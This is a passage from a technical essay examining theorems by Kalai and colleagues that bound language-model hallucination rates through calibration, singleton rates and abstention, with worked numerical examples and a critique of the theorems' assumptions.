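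The inequality also sets a minimum miscalibration for an error-free model. In the birthday example, a model that never errs but cannot classify the unknown birthdays has a δ of at least 0.1945. Kalai and colleagues describe how to build an error-free system from a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It answers "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and responds "I don't know" to anything it cannot look up or compute. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. The theorem also applies to post-trained models, but post-training optimises objectives other than cross-entropy, so there is no reason to expect δ to stay small.

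### Questions with only one valid response

The fraction in the theorem depends on K, the number of wrong answers to the prompt that has the fewest. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so if users ever ask such a question, K and the threshold are both 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the classifier rejects everything, δ is 0 and err_iiv is one half. The bound is then 1 − k, which is never positive. Because the theorem holds for any prompt distribution μ, one can still apply it to only the prompts with many wrong answers and multiply the result by their share of all prompts. But δ then has to be small on those prompts, and it may not be, even if its average over all prompts is small.

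Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions. Each prompt has exactly one valid response, so "I don't know" counts as an error. Let C be the smallest number of options for any question. Then there is some threshold t, not necessarily 1/K, for which

error rate ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · err_iiv(t)

where err_iiv(t) is the misclassification rate of the classifier that accepts responses with a probability above t. There is no deduction for calibration or for the number of valid responses.

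The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives a short proof that picks the threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so the chance of accepting a response is p̂(r | c). The classifier rejects the right answer as often as the model fails to give it, so these mistakes contribute half the model's error rate to the expected misclassification rate. Accepted wrong answers contribute at most the error rate divided by 2(C − 1), because the Is-It-Valid problem spreads its wrong examples over at least C − 1 options. The expected misclassification rate is therefore at most the error rate times C/(2(C − 1)). At least one threshold has a misclassification rate no higher than the average, and rearranging gives the theorem.

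In the birthday example without the option to abstain, C is 365. The misclassification rate is 0.10 at every threshold below 1, both for the model that picks a random date and for the one that always answers 1 January. The bound is 2 × 364/365 × 0.10, or 0.1995, which equals the error rate of both models. If a model must answer, overconfidence doesn't help it avoid errors, so the theorem needs no condition on calibration. In the theorem with abstention, δ distinguishes a model that guesses from one that declines to answer.

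The multiple-choice theorem also applies to errors not caused by missing facts. A model may be unable to represent a distinction, however much data it sees. Kalai and colleagues measure this limitation with a quantity from agnostic learning, the study of how well a restricted family of classifiers can do when it may contain no perfect classifier for the task. For a given architecture, let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any choice of parameters and threshold can achieve. Every model with that architecture then has an error rate of at least 2(1 − 1/C) · opt.

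The paper's example uses the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predict each word from only the two before it. The example has two equally common prompts, each with the same two possible responses.

| Prompt | "her mind" | "his mind" |
|---|---|---|
| "She lost it and was completely out of" | valid | error |
| "He lost it and was completely out of" | error | valid |

Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model must give "her mind" the same probability after each. Whatever the threshold, the classifier accepts "her mind" in both cases or in neither, so it is right once and wrong once. The same is true of "his mind". The lowest possible misclassification rate is therefore one half, and with C = 2 the error rate is at least 2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one half. For example, a model that outputs "her mind" 70% of the time and "his mind" 30% of the time errs on 30% of the first prompts and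 70% of the second, which averages to 50%. A model that uses more preceding words could solve the problem, but the amount of data such n-gram models need grows exponentially with the number of words.

Modern models have similar difficulties with letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter before answering and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data and infer that the error comes from a poor model.

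Kalai and colleagues suggest the same kind of explanation for invented references, which the 2023 theorem could not account for. In the peer-reviewed version, they propose that a neural network may store publication titles less reliably than a database would. The 2025 theorem is compatible with this explanation but doesn't test it. Confirming it would require measuring how often the models mistake invented references for real ones.

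### Prompts that are hard to compute

A third source of misclassification is computation. In an appendix to the preprint, Kalai and colleagues consider prompts of the form "What is the decryption of h?", where h is a message encrypted with a secret key that two parties share and use to encrypt and decrypt. In the training distribution, each prompt contains the encryption of a randomly chosen message, and the response is the original message. "I don't know" is also a valid response.

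If the encryption is secure, no efficient algorithm without the key can tell a correct pair of message and encryption from a mismatched one much better than chance. This is the Is-It-Valid problem for these prompts. Kalai and colleagues say that a classifier β-breaks the encryption if its misclassification rate is at most (1 − β)/2. A value of 0 means guessing, and a value of 1 means that the classifier is always right. Substituting this into Theorem 1 shows that if the model's classifier does not β-break the encryption, the model gives wrong decryptions with probability at least

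1 − β − 2/(M − 1) − δ

where M is the number of possible messages. Suppose the messages are four-digit codes, so that M is 10,000, and that β is 0.01. A model with a δ of 0 then gives a wrong code at least 98.98% of the time.

More training data does not necessarily help. Many messages with their encryptions may determine the key in principle, but finding it would take too much computation. An unlisted birthday, by contrast, cannot be found with any amount of computation. Unlike the theorem of Xu and colleagues, this result gives an error rate for each prompt distribution of this form. It assumes that the model's probabilities can be computed efficiently, as they generally can for base models. Otherwise the classifier would not be an efficient algorithm, and the security of the encryption would not constrain it.

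A model can also avoid these errors by always responding "I don't know". Since the training distribution contains only correct decryptions, that model has a δ of 1, and the bound guarantees nothing.

### Word-by-word completion

A common explanation of hallucination is that language models are a kind of autocomplete, and so they start sentences before establishing whether they can finish them truthfully. A model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with a date, even if it can't determine the right one.

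Kalai and colleagues argue that the basic cause of errors is that pretraining fits the model to the distribution of language, not that the model predicts one word at a time. Any probability distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-word probabilities, so every text generator is also a next-word predictor, if one ignores the computation involved. They note that people also speak one word at a time. Theorem 1 uses only the probabilities of complete responses, so a model that produced each response in a single step would have the same misclassification rate, δ and lower bound as a next-word predictor with the same probabilities.

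The title and abstract of the peer-reviewed version emphasise evaluation and "next-word prediction" more, but the argument has not changed. Kalai and colleagues define next-word prediction there as this same factorisation.

The argument shows that the lower bound does not depend on the order in which a model produces words. The order may still cause errors, and Kalai and colleagues allow that a particular architecture can add some. A model that starts a sentence it cannot finish truthfully may well have a higher error rate than the bound requires. The theorem would also apply to that model, but we could not use it to tell which errors came from starting such sentences.

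## Questions with arbitrary answers and the option to abstain

Theorem 1 does not specify a model's misclassification rate. For questions whose answers follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum for this rate from the training data. Theorem 2 of the preprint (Theorem 3 in the peer-reviewed version) shows that a calibrated model's error rate on such questions is at least about the share of training examples that contain the only answer to their question in the training data.

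### The Arbitrary Facts model

Kalai and colleagues define a random world of questions and answers, which they call the Arbitrary Facts model. They fix in advance the prompt distribution μ and, for each prompt c, a set R_c of possible answers and a probability α_c of answering. The correct answer a_c is then drawn uniformly at random from R_c, independently for each prompt. In the training distribution, the response to c is a_c with probability α_c and "I don't know" otherwise. Both responses are valid, and every other answer in R_c is an error.

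For birthdays in a fixed format, R_c contains 365 dates, and 364 of them are errors. Prompts about famous people have a high μ(c). If the data never answer a question, its α_c is 0. Each answer has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations if facts can be worded in several ways, but do not prove this.

Because the draws are independent, knowing any number of people's birthdays doesn't help predict anyone else's. Learning theory measures this kind of difficulty by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. One such set of examples is the claims that each of 1,000 people was born on 1 January. Any subset of these claims could be true while the rest are false, so the dimension is at least 1,000, and it grows with every person added. Horokh and Rizzo contrast this with grammar, whose rules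 have a short description and are therefore much easier to learn.

### The singleton rate

A prompt is a singleton if it appears exactly once in the training data with an answer other than "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. The following ten examples illustrate the definition.

| Birthday asked for | Examples with the date | Examples with "I don't know" | Singleton? |
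|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 4 | 0 | no |
| Mia Holdner | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Jago Pere | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Colin Merivale | 0 | 1 | no |
| Zdan | 0 | 2 | no |

The ten examples contain two singletons, so the singleton rate is 0.20. The prompt about Jago Pere counts as a singleton because only one of its two occurrences has an answer. The prompt about Colin Merivale occurs only once, but without an answer, so it does not count.

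The monofact rate of the 2023 theorem counts facts in documents, whereas the singleton rate counts prompts. Suppose one example asks "When was Mia Holdner born?" and another asks "What is Mia Holdner's birthday?", and both give the date. The fact occurs twice, so it does not count toward the monofact rate, but each prompt is answered only once, so both are singletons. If every question has a single wording and an abstention counts as a document without a fact, the two rates are practically the same.

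Kalai and colleagues summarise the result with an example: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This wording is less precise than the theorem, because neither of the theorem's rates is a share of facts. The singleton rate divides by the number of training examples. In the table, two of the three birthdays in the data appear exactly once, which is 67% of the facts but gives a singleton rate of 20%. The error rate is a share of the questions users ask, and most of those may be about Einstein.

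The singleton rate estimates a version of the missing mass that allows for abstention. A prompt is unanswered if the training data contain no answer to it. The missing mass, MM, is the probability that a new example from the training distribution answers an unanswered prompt, which equals the sum of μ(c) · α_c over all unanswered prompts. A prompt that has no chance of being answered under the training distribution adds nothing to this sum.

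Kalai and colleagues show that the estimate works by replacing every example containing "I don't know" with the same item, regardless of its prompt. The ordinary Good-Turing guarantee then applies to the altered sample. The new item can change the number of singletons by at most one, and if it does not appear in the sample, its probability is almost certainly tiny. With a million examples, the singleton rate and the missing mass differ by at most 1.1 percentage points at 99% confidence.

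### Theorem 2

The first half of the theorem is a lower bound for every training algorithm. With probability at least 99% over the correct answers and the training examples,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/min |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 in the second term is the number of valid responses to each prompt, which are the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for sampling error, and δ is the single-threshold miscalibration from Theorem 1.

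The second half is an upper bound for one particular algorithm. It is efficient, its model has a δ of zero, and with probability at least 99%

error rate ≤ sr − sr/(max |E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20, every question has 364 wrong answers, and δ is zero.

| | 1 million examples | 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Deduction for valid responses | 0.005 | 0.005 |
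| Deduction for sampling error | 0.118 | 0.015 |
| Minimum error rate of any calibrated model | 0.077 | 0.180 |
| Maximum error rate of the particular algorithm | 0.212 | 0.201 |

With 100 million examples, the two bounds are close together, and a calibrated model must get at least 18% of questions wrong. With 1 million, the minimum is about 8%, and below about 330,000 the lower bound is negative. It is also negative when nearly every answer occurs repeatedly, as with country capitals, which Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely get wrong. In contrast, some dates of birth and death occur only once, in a single obituary.

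### Drawing the answers after training

To use Theorem 1, Kalai and colleagues need to show that the classifier built from the model often mislabels answers to unanswered prompts. As in the 2023 proof, they reverse the order of the random draws. The training data contain no information about the answer to an unanswered prompt, because the chance of an abstention doesn't depend on the right answer. We can therefore imagine that the model is trained first and the missing answers are drawn afterwards. By then, the model's probabilities already determine which dates the classifier accepts for each person.

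Suppose the classifier accepts 100 of the 365 dates for Zdan. His birthday, drawn afterwards, is outside those 100 with probability 265/365, so the classifier rejects the right date 72.6% of the time. On average it also accepts 27.4% of the wrong dates. If right and wrong dates are equally common, it mislabels half of them. The result is the same for any number of accepted dates, because accepting more dates lowers the first error rate and raises the second by the same amount. If the training distribution includes abstentions, wrong dates outnumber right ones in the Is-It-Valid problem, and the proof leaves out the surplus.

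The expected misclassification rate is therefore at least half the missing mass. Doubling this lower bound, as in Theorem 1, gives the missing mass, which is close to the singleton rate.

This argument concerns the average over possible answers, but a guarantee at 99% confidence must also account for lucky guesses. If one unanswered question made up the whole missing mass, a model that happened to guess its answer would make no errors. But the training data almost certainly contain the answer to any question that common. A million examples very likely include an answer to every prompt that has more than about a 1 in 51,000 chance of appearing with one. The missing mass is then spread over many questions with independent answers, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the total error is likely to fall below its mean.

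The guarantee for a million examples is weak mostly because Kalai and colleagues simplified the formula, which made the deduction for sampling error larger than the proof requires. The separate error terms in the proof add up to about 0.027, but the simpler expression that replaces them comes to 0.118. With the original terms, the minimum error rate in the example would be about 0.167 instead of 0.077.

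### A calibrated algorithm close to the bound

The algorithm in the second half of the theorem memorises every answer in the training data. For a prompt with a known answer, its model gives that answer with probability α_c and otherwise abstains, exactly as the training distribution does. For a prompt with no answer in the data, it abstains with the same probability, 1 − α_c, and otherwise picks one of the possible answers uniformly at random. The algorithm needs to know α_c even for prompts it has never seen. The Arbitrary Facts model permits this because α_c is fixed in advance, but a real training algorithm would have to estimate it.

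The model errs only when it guesses, and a guess among 365 dates is wrong 364 times in 365, so its error rate is 364/365 of the missing mass. The model is calibrated at every threshold, not just the one in the theorem. All guesses for a given prompt have the same probability, so a threshold includes either all of them or none, and their total probability matches the training distribution.

This is also the best possible predictor of new examples. Given the training data, the true probability of each possible answer to an unanswered prompt is α_c divided by the number of possible answers, and no other probabilities give a lower expected cross-entropy loss. So a learner that makes full use of the data, and is judged only on prediction, still makes errors at about the singleton rate.

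The algorithm also shows what happens when the training data contain abstentions. Suppose users ask about 1,000 people equally often, and there are 916 training examples. The table gives averages over all possible training sets.

| Training distribution | Missing mass | Error rate | Share of dates given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 40.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% |
| Answers every question half the time | 31.6% | 31.5% | 63.1% |
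| Always answers about 500 people, never about the others | 20.0% | 19.9% | 39.9% |

In the second row, the model makes fewer errors because it abstains half the time. But the data also contain only half as many answers to learn from, so when the model gives a date, it is wrong more often than in the first row. Abstentions help more in the third row, where they always concern the same people and the model learns nothing false by imitating the abstentions. Even there, 39.9% of the dates it gives are wrong.

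In the peer-reviewed version, Kalai and colleagues reject, based on their analysis, the conjecture that removing errors from the training data and adding abstentions would prevent most hallucinations. The table supports their conclusion for abstentions that are unrelated to what the model has learned. A writer's "I don't know" reflects what the writer knows, so a model that imitates it will abstain on some questions it could answer and guess on others it could not.

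### Abstaining more often than the data

A model can avoid errors by abstaining on every unanswered prompt. Suppose it otherwise behaves like the algorithm above. On unanswered prompts, it puts all of its probability on "I don't know", which is above the threshold, while the training distribution gives that response only 1 − α_c. The difference, averaged over prompts, is the sum of μ(c) · α_c over the unanswered ones. So δ equals the missing mass and cancels the lower bound.

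Partial abstention has a proportional effect. Suppose the training distribution contains no abstentions and the missing mass is 0.20. The following models differ only in how often they guess on unanswered prompts.

| Share of unanswered prompts on which the model guesses | Error rate | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1995 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.0997 | 0.10 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.20 |

Each percentage point of errors avoided adds about one percentage point to δ, so the theorem is nearly exact for these models. A model that responds to every prompt with "I don't know" has a δ of 1 if the training distribution contains no abstentions, and 0.70 if 30% of its responses are abstentions.

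Pretraining penalizes a model that abstains whenever it doesn't know the answer, because the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the response in the data. If that response is a date the model can't know, a model that always guesses, giving all 365 dates equal probability, has a loss of log₂ 365, or 8.5 bits. A model that abstains half the time gives each date half as much probability, so its loss is 9.5 bits. The loss is 15.2 bits if the model abstains 99% of the time, and infinite if it always abstains. The expected loss on an unanswered prompt is lowest when the model's abstention rate matches that of the training distribution.

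Abstaining more often than the training data does is therefore a form of miscalibration in this theory, but δ is a reliable measure of this only when the model lacks the answer. Suppose the training distribution always gives Einstein's birthday, and a model gives the right date 1% of the time and abstains otherwise. The model's probabilities for both responses are above the threshold of 1/364, or 0.27%, so T contains everything that either distribution produces for this prompt, and the prompt contributes zero to δ despite the excess abstention. The lower bound is unaffected, because the classifier still labels Einstein's birthday correctly.

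The theorem therefore allows for a model that never hallucinates, as long as it departs from the training distribution on questions it cannot answer. Whether post-training produces such a model depends on how developers reward abstentions, which Theorem 2 does not cover.

### What the theorem adds to the 2023 result

The 2023 theorem bounds the share of a model's unprompted texts that are false. Theorem 2 bounds the share of wrong answers to questions drawn from any distribution μ, as long as the training examples follow μ too. Treating each person's birthday as a separate type of fact in the 2023 theorem gave a negative bound, no matter how much data there was. Theorem 2 avoids this by counting singletons across all prompts together.

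The Arbitrary Facts model also changes what the theory assumes about facts. Kalai and Vempala's strict regularity assumption fails for birthdays, as it does for lunches. In the Arbitrary Facts model, each question has exactly one right answer, so a known answer rules out the alternatives without affecting any other question. Questions can also differ in popularity and in their number of possible answers, and the learner may know these differences. But the model requires the answers to different questions to be independent, which the 2023 theorem does not.

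Having independent answers makes the bound much stronger for questions with few possible answers. The 2023 bound deducts 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods, and the factor of 300 comes from Markov's inequality. With independent answers, lucky guesses on some questions tend to be offset by wrong ones on others, and the corresponding deduction in Theorem 2 is only 2/min |E_c|. The table compares the two formulas at 99% confidence, for a monofact rate or singleton rate of 0.20 and no miscalibration.

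| Wrong answers per question | Training examples | 2023 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 364 | 1 million | −0.631 | 0.077 |
| 364 | 100 million | −0.625 | 0.180 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 0.193 | 0.082 |
| 1 million | 100 million | 0.199 | 0.185 |

For questions about birthdays, the 2023 formula guarantees nothing, while the new one gives a useful lower bound on the error rate. For questions about lunches, with a million possible answers, the 2023 formula gives the higher bound because it subtracts less for sampling error. The two formulas bound different error rates, so the higher bound does not imply more wrong answers to users' questions.

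The other addition is abstention. In the 2023 theory, a model could avoid hallucination by making no claims, but it would then be miscalibrated. Theorem 2 applies the option of making no claim to individual questions. It distinguishes questions that go unanswered in the data because people decline to answer them from questions the data do not yet cover, and only the second kind raises the minimum error rate.

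Kalai and colleagues describe the 2023 theorem as a special case of their reduction from classification to generation. That reduction is Theorem 1, which includes unprompted text as the case of an empty prompt. Theorem 2 does not yield the 2023 theorem in that case. If the empty prompt is the only prompt, the Arbitrary Facts model contains one question with one right answer, so the singleton rate is at most 1/N and the bound is negative. Theorem 2 is therefore better described as a counterpart of the 2023 theorem for questions than as a generalisation of it.

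## Where the assumptions of the prompted theorem fail

Theorem 1 relates several properties of a single model and holds for every prompt distribution, so most objections concern its use: whether one can estimate its terms from training data, and whether the resulting bound is high enough to matter. Theorem 2, which replaces the misclassification rate with the singleton rate, requires stronger assumptions and can overstate the error rate when those assumptions fail. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, and others follow from the formulas by simple arithmetic.

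### Different prompts in training and use

Kalai and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that training and user prompts are identical, and they expect even higher error rates when the two differ. For example, the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare in training data, and some models answer it wrongly.

The error rate can also fall, because it is an average over prompts. The model in the earlier birthday example gives the right date for everyone in its training data and a random date for everyone else. In the training distribution, 20% of prompts are about people missing from the data, but users may ask about them more or less often.

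| Share of prompts about people missing from the data | Error rate | Theorem 1 bound for the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (training distribution) | 0.1995 | 0.1945 |
| 2% (in use) | 0.0199 | 0.0145 |
| 60% (in use) | 0.5984 | 0.5945 |

Theorem 1 is correct in every row if one computes its terms with the prompts in that row. A bound of 19% computed from the training distribution would not apply to users who ask mostly about famous people, who would see an error rate of 2%. Das and Srivastava also suggest that the unprompted theory's conclusions may become stronger in realistic settings, but the second row shows that this is not true of the error rate.

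A weaker guarantee holds if the difference between the two distributions is limited. If users ask every question at least a tenth as often as it occurs in the training distribution, the error rate in use is at least a tenth of the original rate. In the second row this gives a minimum of 0.0195, just below the true value. But the guarantee disappears if users never ask some of the questions in the training distribution, and checking the condition requires records of what users ask.

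*HalluGuard* (2026) includes the shift in its bound on hallucination risk, as a term for the Wasserstein distance between two prompt distributions. This distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The bound combines an approximation result with a concentration result, which both limit errors from above. A larger distance therefore raises the maximum risk but does not necessarily mean that the model makes more errors. The distance is also never negative, so the term cannot reflect a shift that helps, such as the one from 20% to 2%.

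### Errors in the training data

Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training data and expect more errors when the data contain falsehoods, which base models may copy. They do not treat this case formally, but their proof needs only a small change to cover it. Suppose a share η of training responses is wrong, and the Is-It-Valid problem takes its valid examples only from the correct ones. The same steps then give

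error rate ≥ 2(1 − η) · err_iiv − max |V_c| / min |E_c| − δ

The assumption of error-free data is fairly harmless. If 5% of the responses in the data are wrong and the other figures in the birthday example stay the same, the guaranteed minimum error rate falls only from 0.1945 to 0.1845, although a model that copies the wrong responses will probably make more errors than before.

Correct data can also become wrong. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) points out that some errors arise because outside standards change. If 5% of the answers to users' questions have changed since training, a model that reproduces the training distribution perfectly is wrong at least 5% of the time. The old answers now count as errors in the training data, so this is the same case as before with η = 0.05.

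### Constants that depend on the most extreme prompts

A single yes-or-no question makes the bound of Theorem 1 useless, even if users ask it only once in a billion prompts. Two prompts that cause no problem separately can also make the bound useless together, because its fraction divides the largest number of valid responses to any prompt by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt.

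For example, a prompt may ask for a short biography that can include up to 20 dates. A biography is valid if every date it includes is right, and any of them can be left out, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 valid responses. There are about 366²⁰ plausible responses, so the ratio of valid to wrong responses is below 10⁻⁴⁵. For birthday questions, the ratio is 2/364. But if μ includes both kinds of prompt, the fraction in the theorem divides the number of valid biographies by the number of wrong birthday answers. This gives 1,048,576/364, or about 2,900, which makes the bound negative.

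Besides applying the theorem to one class of prompts at a time, one can give each prompt its own threshold of 1/|E_c| instead of using one threshold for all. Both steps of the proof still work, and the result is

error rate ≥ 2 · err_iiv − average of min(1, |V_c|/|E_c|) − δ

where the average is over prompts drawn from μ, and err_iiv and δ use the new thresholds. A rare prompt now has a small effect, because it can add no more than its own probability to the deduction.

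Suppose that the model errs only on birthdays missing from its data, which again make up 20% of birthday questions, and that it is calibrated at the new thresholds.

| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Valid responses | Wrong responses | Capped ratio | Contribution to err_iiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 90% | 2 | 364 | 0.0055 | 0.090 |
| Yes or no | 5% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Biography | 5% | about 1 million | about 10⁵¹ | nearly 0 | 0 |

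The misclassification rate is 0.115 and the average ratio is 0.055, so the error rate is at least 2 × 0.115 − 0.055, or 0.175. The true rate is 0.1795. With the original constants, the fraction would be more than a million. The classifier rejects every answer to the yes-or-no questions, so they contribute nothing to the new bound. But they no longer spoil the result for the other prompts.

A separate bound for one class of prompts also needs a small δ within that class.

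### Calibration that holds only on average

δ can be zero over all prompts because large deviations in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose half of the prompts ask for the birthdays of athletes and half for those of composers, and the training distribution always gives the right date. A post-trained model cannot identify the birthdays of 30% of the athletes and abstains on all of those prompts. It can identify every composer's birthday but gives the right date only 70% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the 364 wrong dates at random.

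| Prompts | err_iiv | p̂(T) − p(T) | Theorem 1 bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 0.15 | +0.30 | −0.0055 | 0 |
| Composers | 0 | −0.30 | −0.3055 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.075 | 0 | 0.1445 | 0.15 |

The bound for both groups together is valid and nearly exact. However, anyone who assumed that δ is zero for athletes because it is zero overall would calculate a minimum error rate of 0.2945 for a group on which the model never errs. The same problem arises when prompts shift. If users begin to ask only about athletes, δ rises from 0 to 0.30 without any change in the model.

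The composers' row shows that the absolute value in δ discards useful information. The proof needs a deduction only if the model produces responses above the threshold more often than the training distribution does, so one can replace δ with the signed difference p̂(T) − p(T). For composers this difference is −0.30, which raises the bound from −0.3055 to 0.2945. The bound for athletes stays at −0.0055, and the bound for both groups together is the average of the two signed bounds.

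A possible repair is to require calibration within groups. *Multicalibration* requires a predictor to be calibrated in every group of a chosen collection, where groups may overlap. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* explains that overlap matters because a method that divides inputs into separate groups and calibrates each one cannot handle an input that belongs to several groups. A question about an Olympic athlete who also composed music belongs to both groups in the example.

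Researchers have applied this idea to scores that estimate whether a response is correct, for instance in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses it for a hallucination predictor built with the model Qwen3-8B and four question-answering benchmarks. The groups depend on the question's topic, the model's written reasoning, or both. One of the comparison methods ignores groups and replaces each score with the average accuracy of all responses with similar scores. The audit reports the calibration error of the worst topic as well as the mean over topics, because the mean can be low even when one topic is badly calibrated.

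These methods calibrate a separate score for a finished response. A version of Theorem 1 for groups would instead require the model's own response probabilities to satisfy the condition on δ in each group. The argument that pretraining makes δ small extends to groups if the model can adjust its probabilities for one group without changing the others. Multiplying the probabilities above the threshold by a factor s for that group alone changes the loss at a rate equal to the group's share of prompts times its signed difference. This difference must therefore be zero for each such group at a minimum of the loss.

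However, the incentive is weak for small groups. In the earlier calculation, correcting a model that produced responses above the threshold 90% of the time instead of 80% saved 0.064 bits per text. If the same error affects only a group with 0.1% of the prompts, the average saving is 0.000064 bits, which may be too small to detect in a finite training sample.

Auditing also requires more data. For one group, 10,000 training responses and 10,000 model responses are enough to estimate the difference to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. A thousand separate groups would need 10 million of each for the same precision. Overlapping groups can share samples, but single-prompt groups would bring back the impractical requirement of calibration for each prompt.

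### Questions that share an answer

Theorem 2 assumes that the right answers to different prompts are independent. Paraphrases are the simplest violation, because a model that has seen one wording of a question answered may be able to answer the others.

Suppose users ask about a million people equally often, each in ten equally common wordings. The training data contain five million examples, all with the right date. There are two ways to count singletons.

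| Method of counting | Expected singleton rate | Theorem 2 bound for a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Each wording separately | 0.607 | 0.544 |
| All wordings about a person together | 0.007 | negative |

A model that recognises all ten wordings lacks the answer only for people who never appear in the data. If it gives random dates for them, its error rate is 0.7% and its δ is zero. Counting each wording separately would imply an error rate of at least 54%. A singleton rate based on the exact text of prompts can therefore be badly misleading. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that answers are independent, because the answers here are not.

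Kalai and colleagues need independence to treat the answer to an unseen prompt as if it were drawn after training. If the model has seen the answer to a paraphrase of the prompt, that answer is already fixed and may have influenced the model. Treating all wordings of a question as one prompt, as in the second row, makes the bound valid again, but too low to be informative in this example.

A model that failed to connect the wordings would err on 60.5% of the prompts, so the same data are compatible with error rates from 0.7% to 60.5%. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations if facts have several wordings. This holds for a model that treats paraphrases as separate questions, but the extra wordings make no difference for a model that connects them perfectly.

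Actual models probably lie between these extremes. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) classifies hallucinations by whether a model's behaviour shows that it has the relevant knowledge, and finds that the labels stabilise after about ten paraphrases of a question. This suggests that a model's answer to one wording of a question is weak evidence about what it can answer. The paper also reviews text-based hallucination research at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and finds that most papers did not test different wordings of a prompt.

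*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* criticises Xu and colleagues' theory because one meaning can correspond to many sentences and one sentence to many meanings. The criticism does not mention Theorem 2, but it also applies to the assumption that each fact has only one wording.

Merging prompts can have the opposite drawback if a model learns a fact in only one direction. A model may be able to name a person's mother but be unable to name the child when given the mother's name. If the training data state every such fact many times, but only in the first direction, the singleton rate is zero. If half of users' questions ask for the second direction and the model guesses wrongly on all of them, its error rate is at least 50%. A lower bound of zero is still correct, since a better algorithm could reverse the facts, but it doesn't predict this model's errors.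 Theorem 1 can account for them through the misclassification rate. The change in direction is also a shift between training and use, and it raises the error rate, as Kalai and colleagues expect.

Answers can depend on each other without being the same. In the original birthday example, the error rate falls from 20% to 10% if half of the people missing from the data have a twin, and the model knows who the twins are and has learned their birthdays. Uzunoglu and colleagues' approach to unprompted text suggests a weaker assumption for such cases. If no answer to an unanswered prompt has a probability above β given the training data, a model that guesses will be wrong on at least a fraction 1 − β of those prompts on average. With a missing mass of 20% and β = 0.5, a model that never abstains has an expected error rate of at least 10%.

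### Long answers and different kinds of error

Theorem 1 counts a biography with one falsehood and a biography with ten as one error each, so the error rate rises with length even when the claims are equally reliable. If each claim is false with probability 2%, independently of the others, a biography with 20 claims contains a falsehood 33% of the time, and one with 100 claims 87% of the time. Kalai and colleagues note that for open-ended prompts it would be natural to consider how many falsehoods a response contains.

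The theorem still gives a minimum for the number of false claims. Every erroneous response contains at least one, so the average number per response is at least the error rate. A lower bound of 0.1945 on the error rate therefore implies at least 19 false claims per 100 responses on average. This bound does not give a useful minimum for the share of claims that are false, because that share also depends on how many claims the responses contain.

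The theory also doesn't account for how serious an error is. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing an expansion of an acronym is less serious than making a false statement about the capacity of a lift, and that overstating the capacity is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. If every error does at least some fixed amount of harm, multiplying the lower bound on the error rate by that amount gives a minimum average harm. But if most errors are trivial, we can learn little from this minimum about the rare serious ones, and a model with fewer errors may do more harm.

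Theorem 1 can fail to give a useful bound when hedged answers count as valid. Kalai and colleagues concede that the categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete, since a model can also hedge, omit details or ask a question. Suppose that a hedge such as "It might be 4/1" is valid whatever the right date is. A birthday question then has 365 more valid responses, one for each date, which makes 367 valid responses and 364 wrong ones. The theorem's ratio of valid to wrong responses therefore exceeds 1, and the bound is never positive.

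A model can use this without increasing δ. For the 20% of birthdays it has not learned, it could output a random date preceded by "It might be". Each hedged response has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so δ remains zero. The misclassification rate also remains 0.10, yet the model makes no errors. Answering all these questions with "I don't know" would instead raise δ to 0.20, because that single response has a high probability.

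This hedging model would not minimise the pretraining loss if the training data contained plain dates, because it assigns plain dates zero probability for people whose dates it has not learned. The example shows that a small δ is too weak a condition when a question has many cautious responses. Grouping all hedged dates into one response before measuring calibration would reveal the change, because the model would produce that response much more often than it appears in the training distribution.

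### Information missing from the prompt

In the theorem, whether a response is an error depends only on the prompt and the response. But it can also depend on information that isn't in the prompt, which Kalai and colleagues call latent context. In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but receives an answer about mobile phones. They suggest extending the theorem's model to include such context.

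The multiple-choice theorem already covers a simple case of ambiguity. Suppose 70% of the users who type a certain question mean mobile phones and 30% mean landlines, and each meaning has a different right answer. For the analysis, one can include the intended meaning in the prompt but hide it from the model. The model gives each answer the same probability whichever meaning the user intended, as the trigram model gave "her mind" the same probability after "She lost it" and "He lost it".

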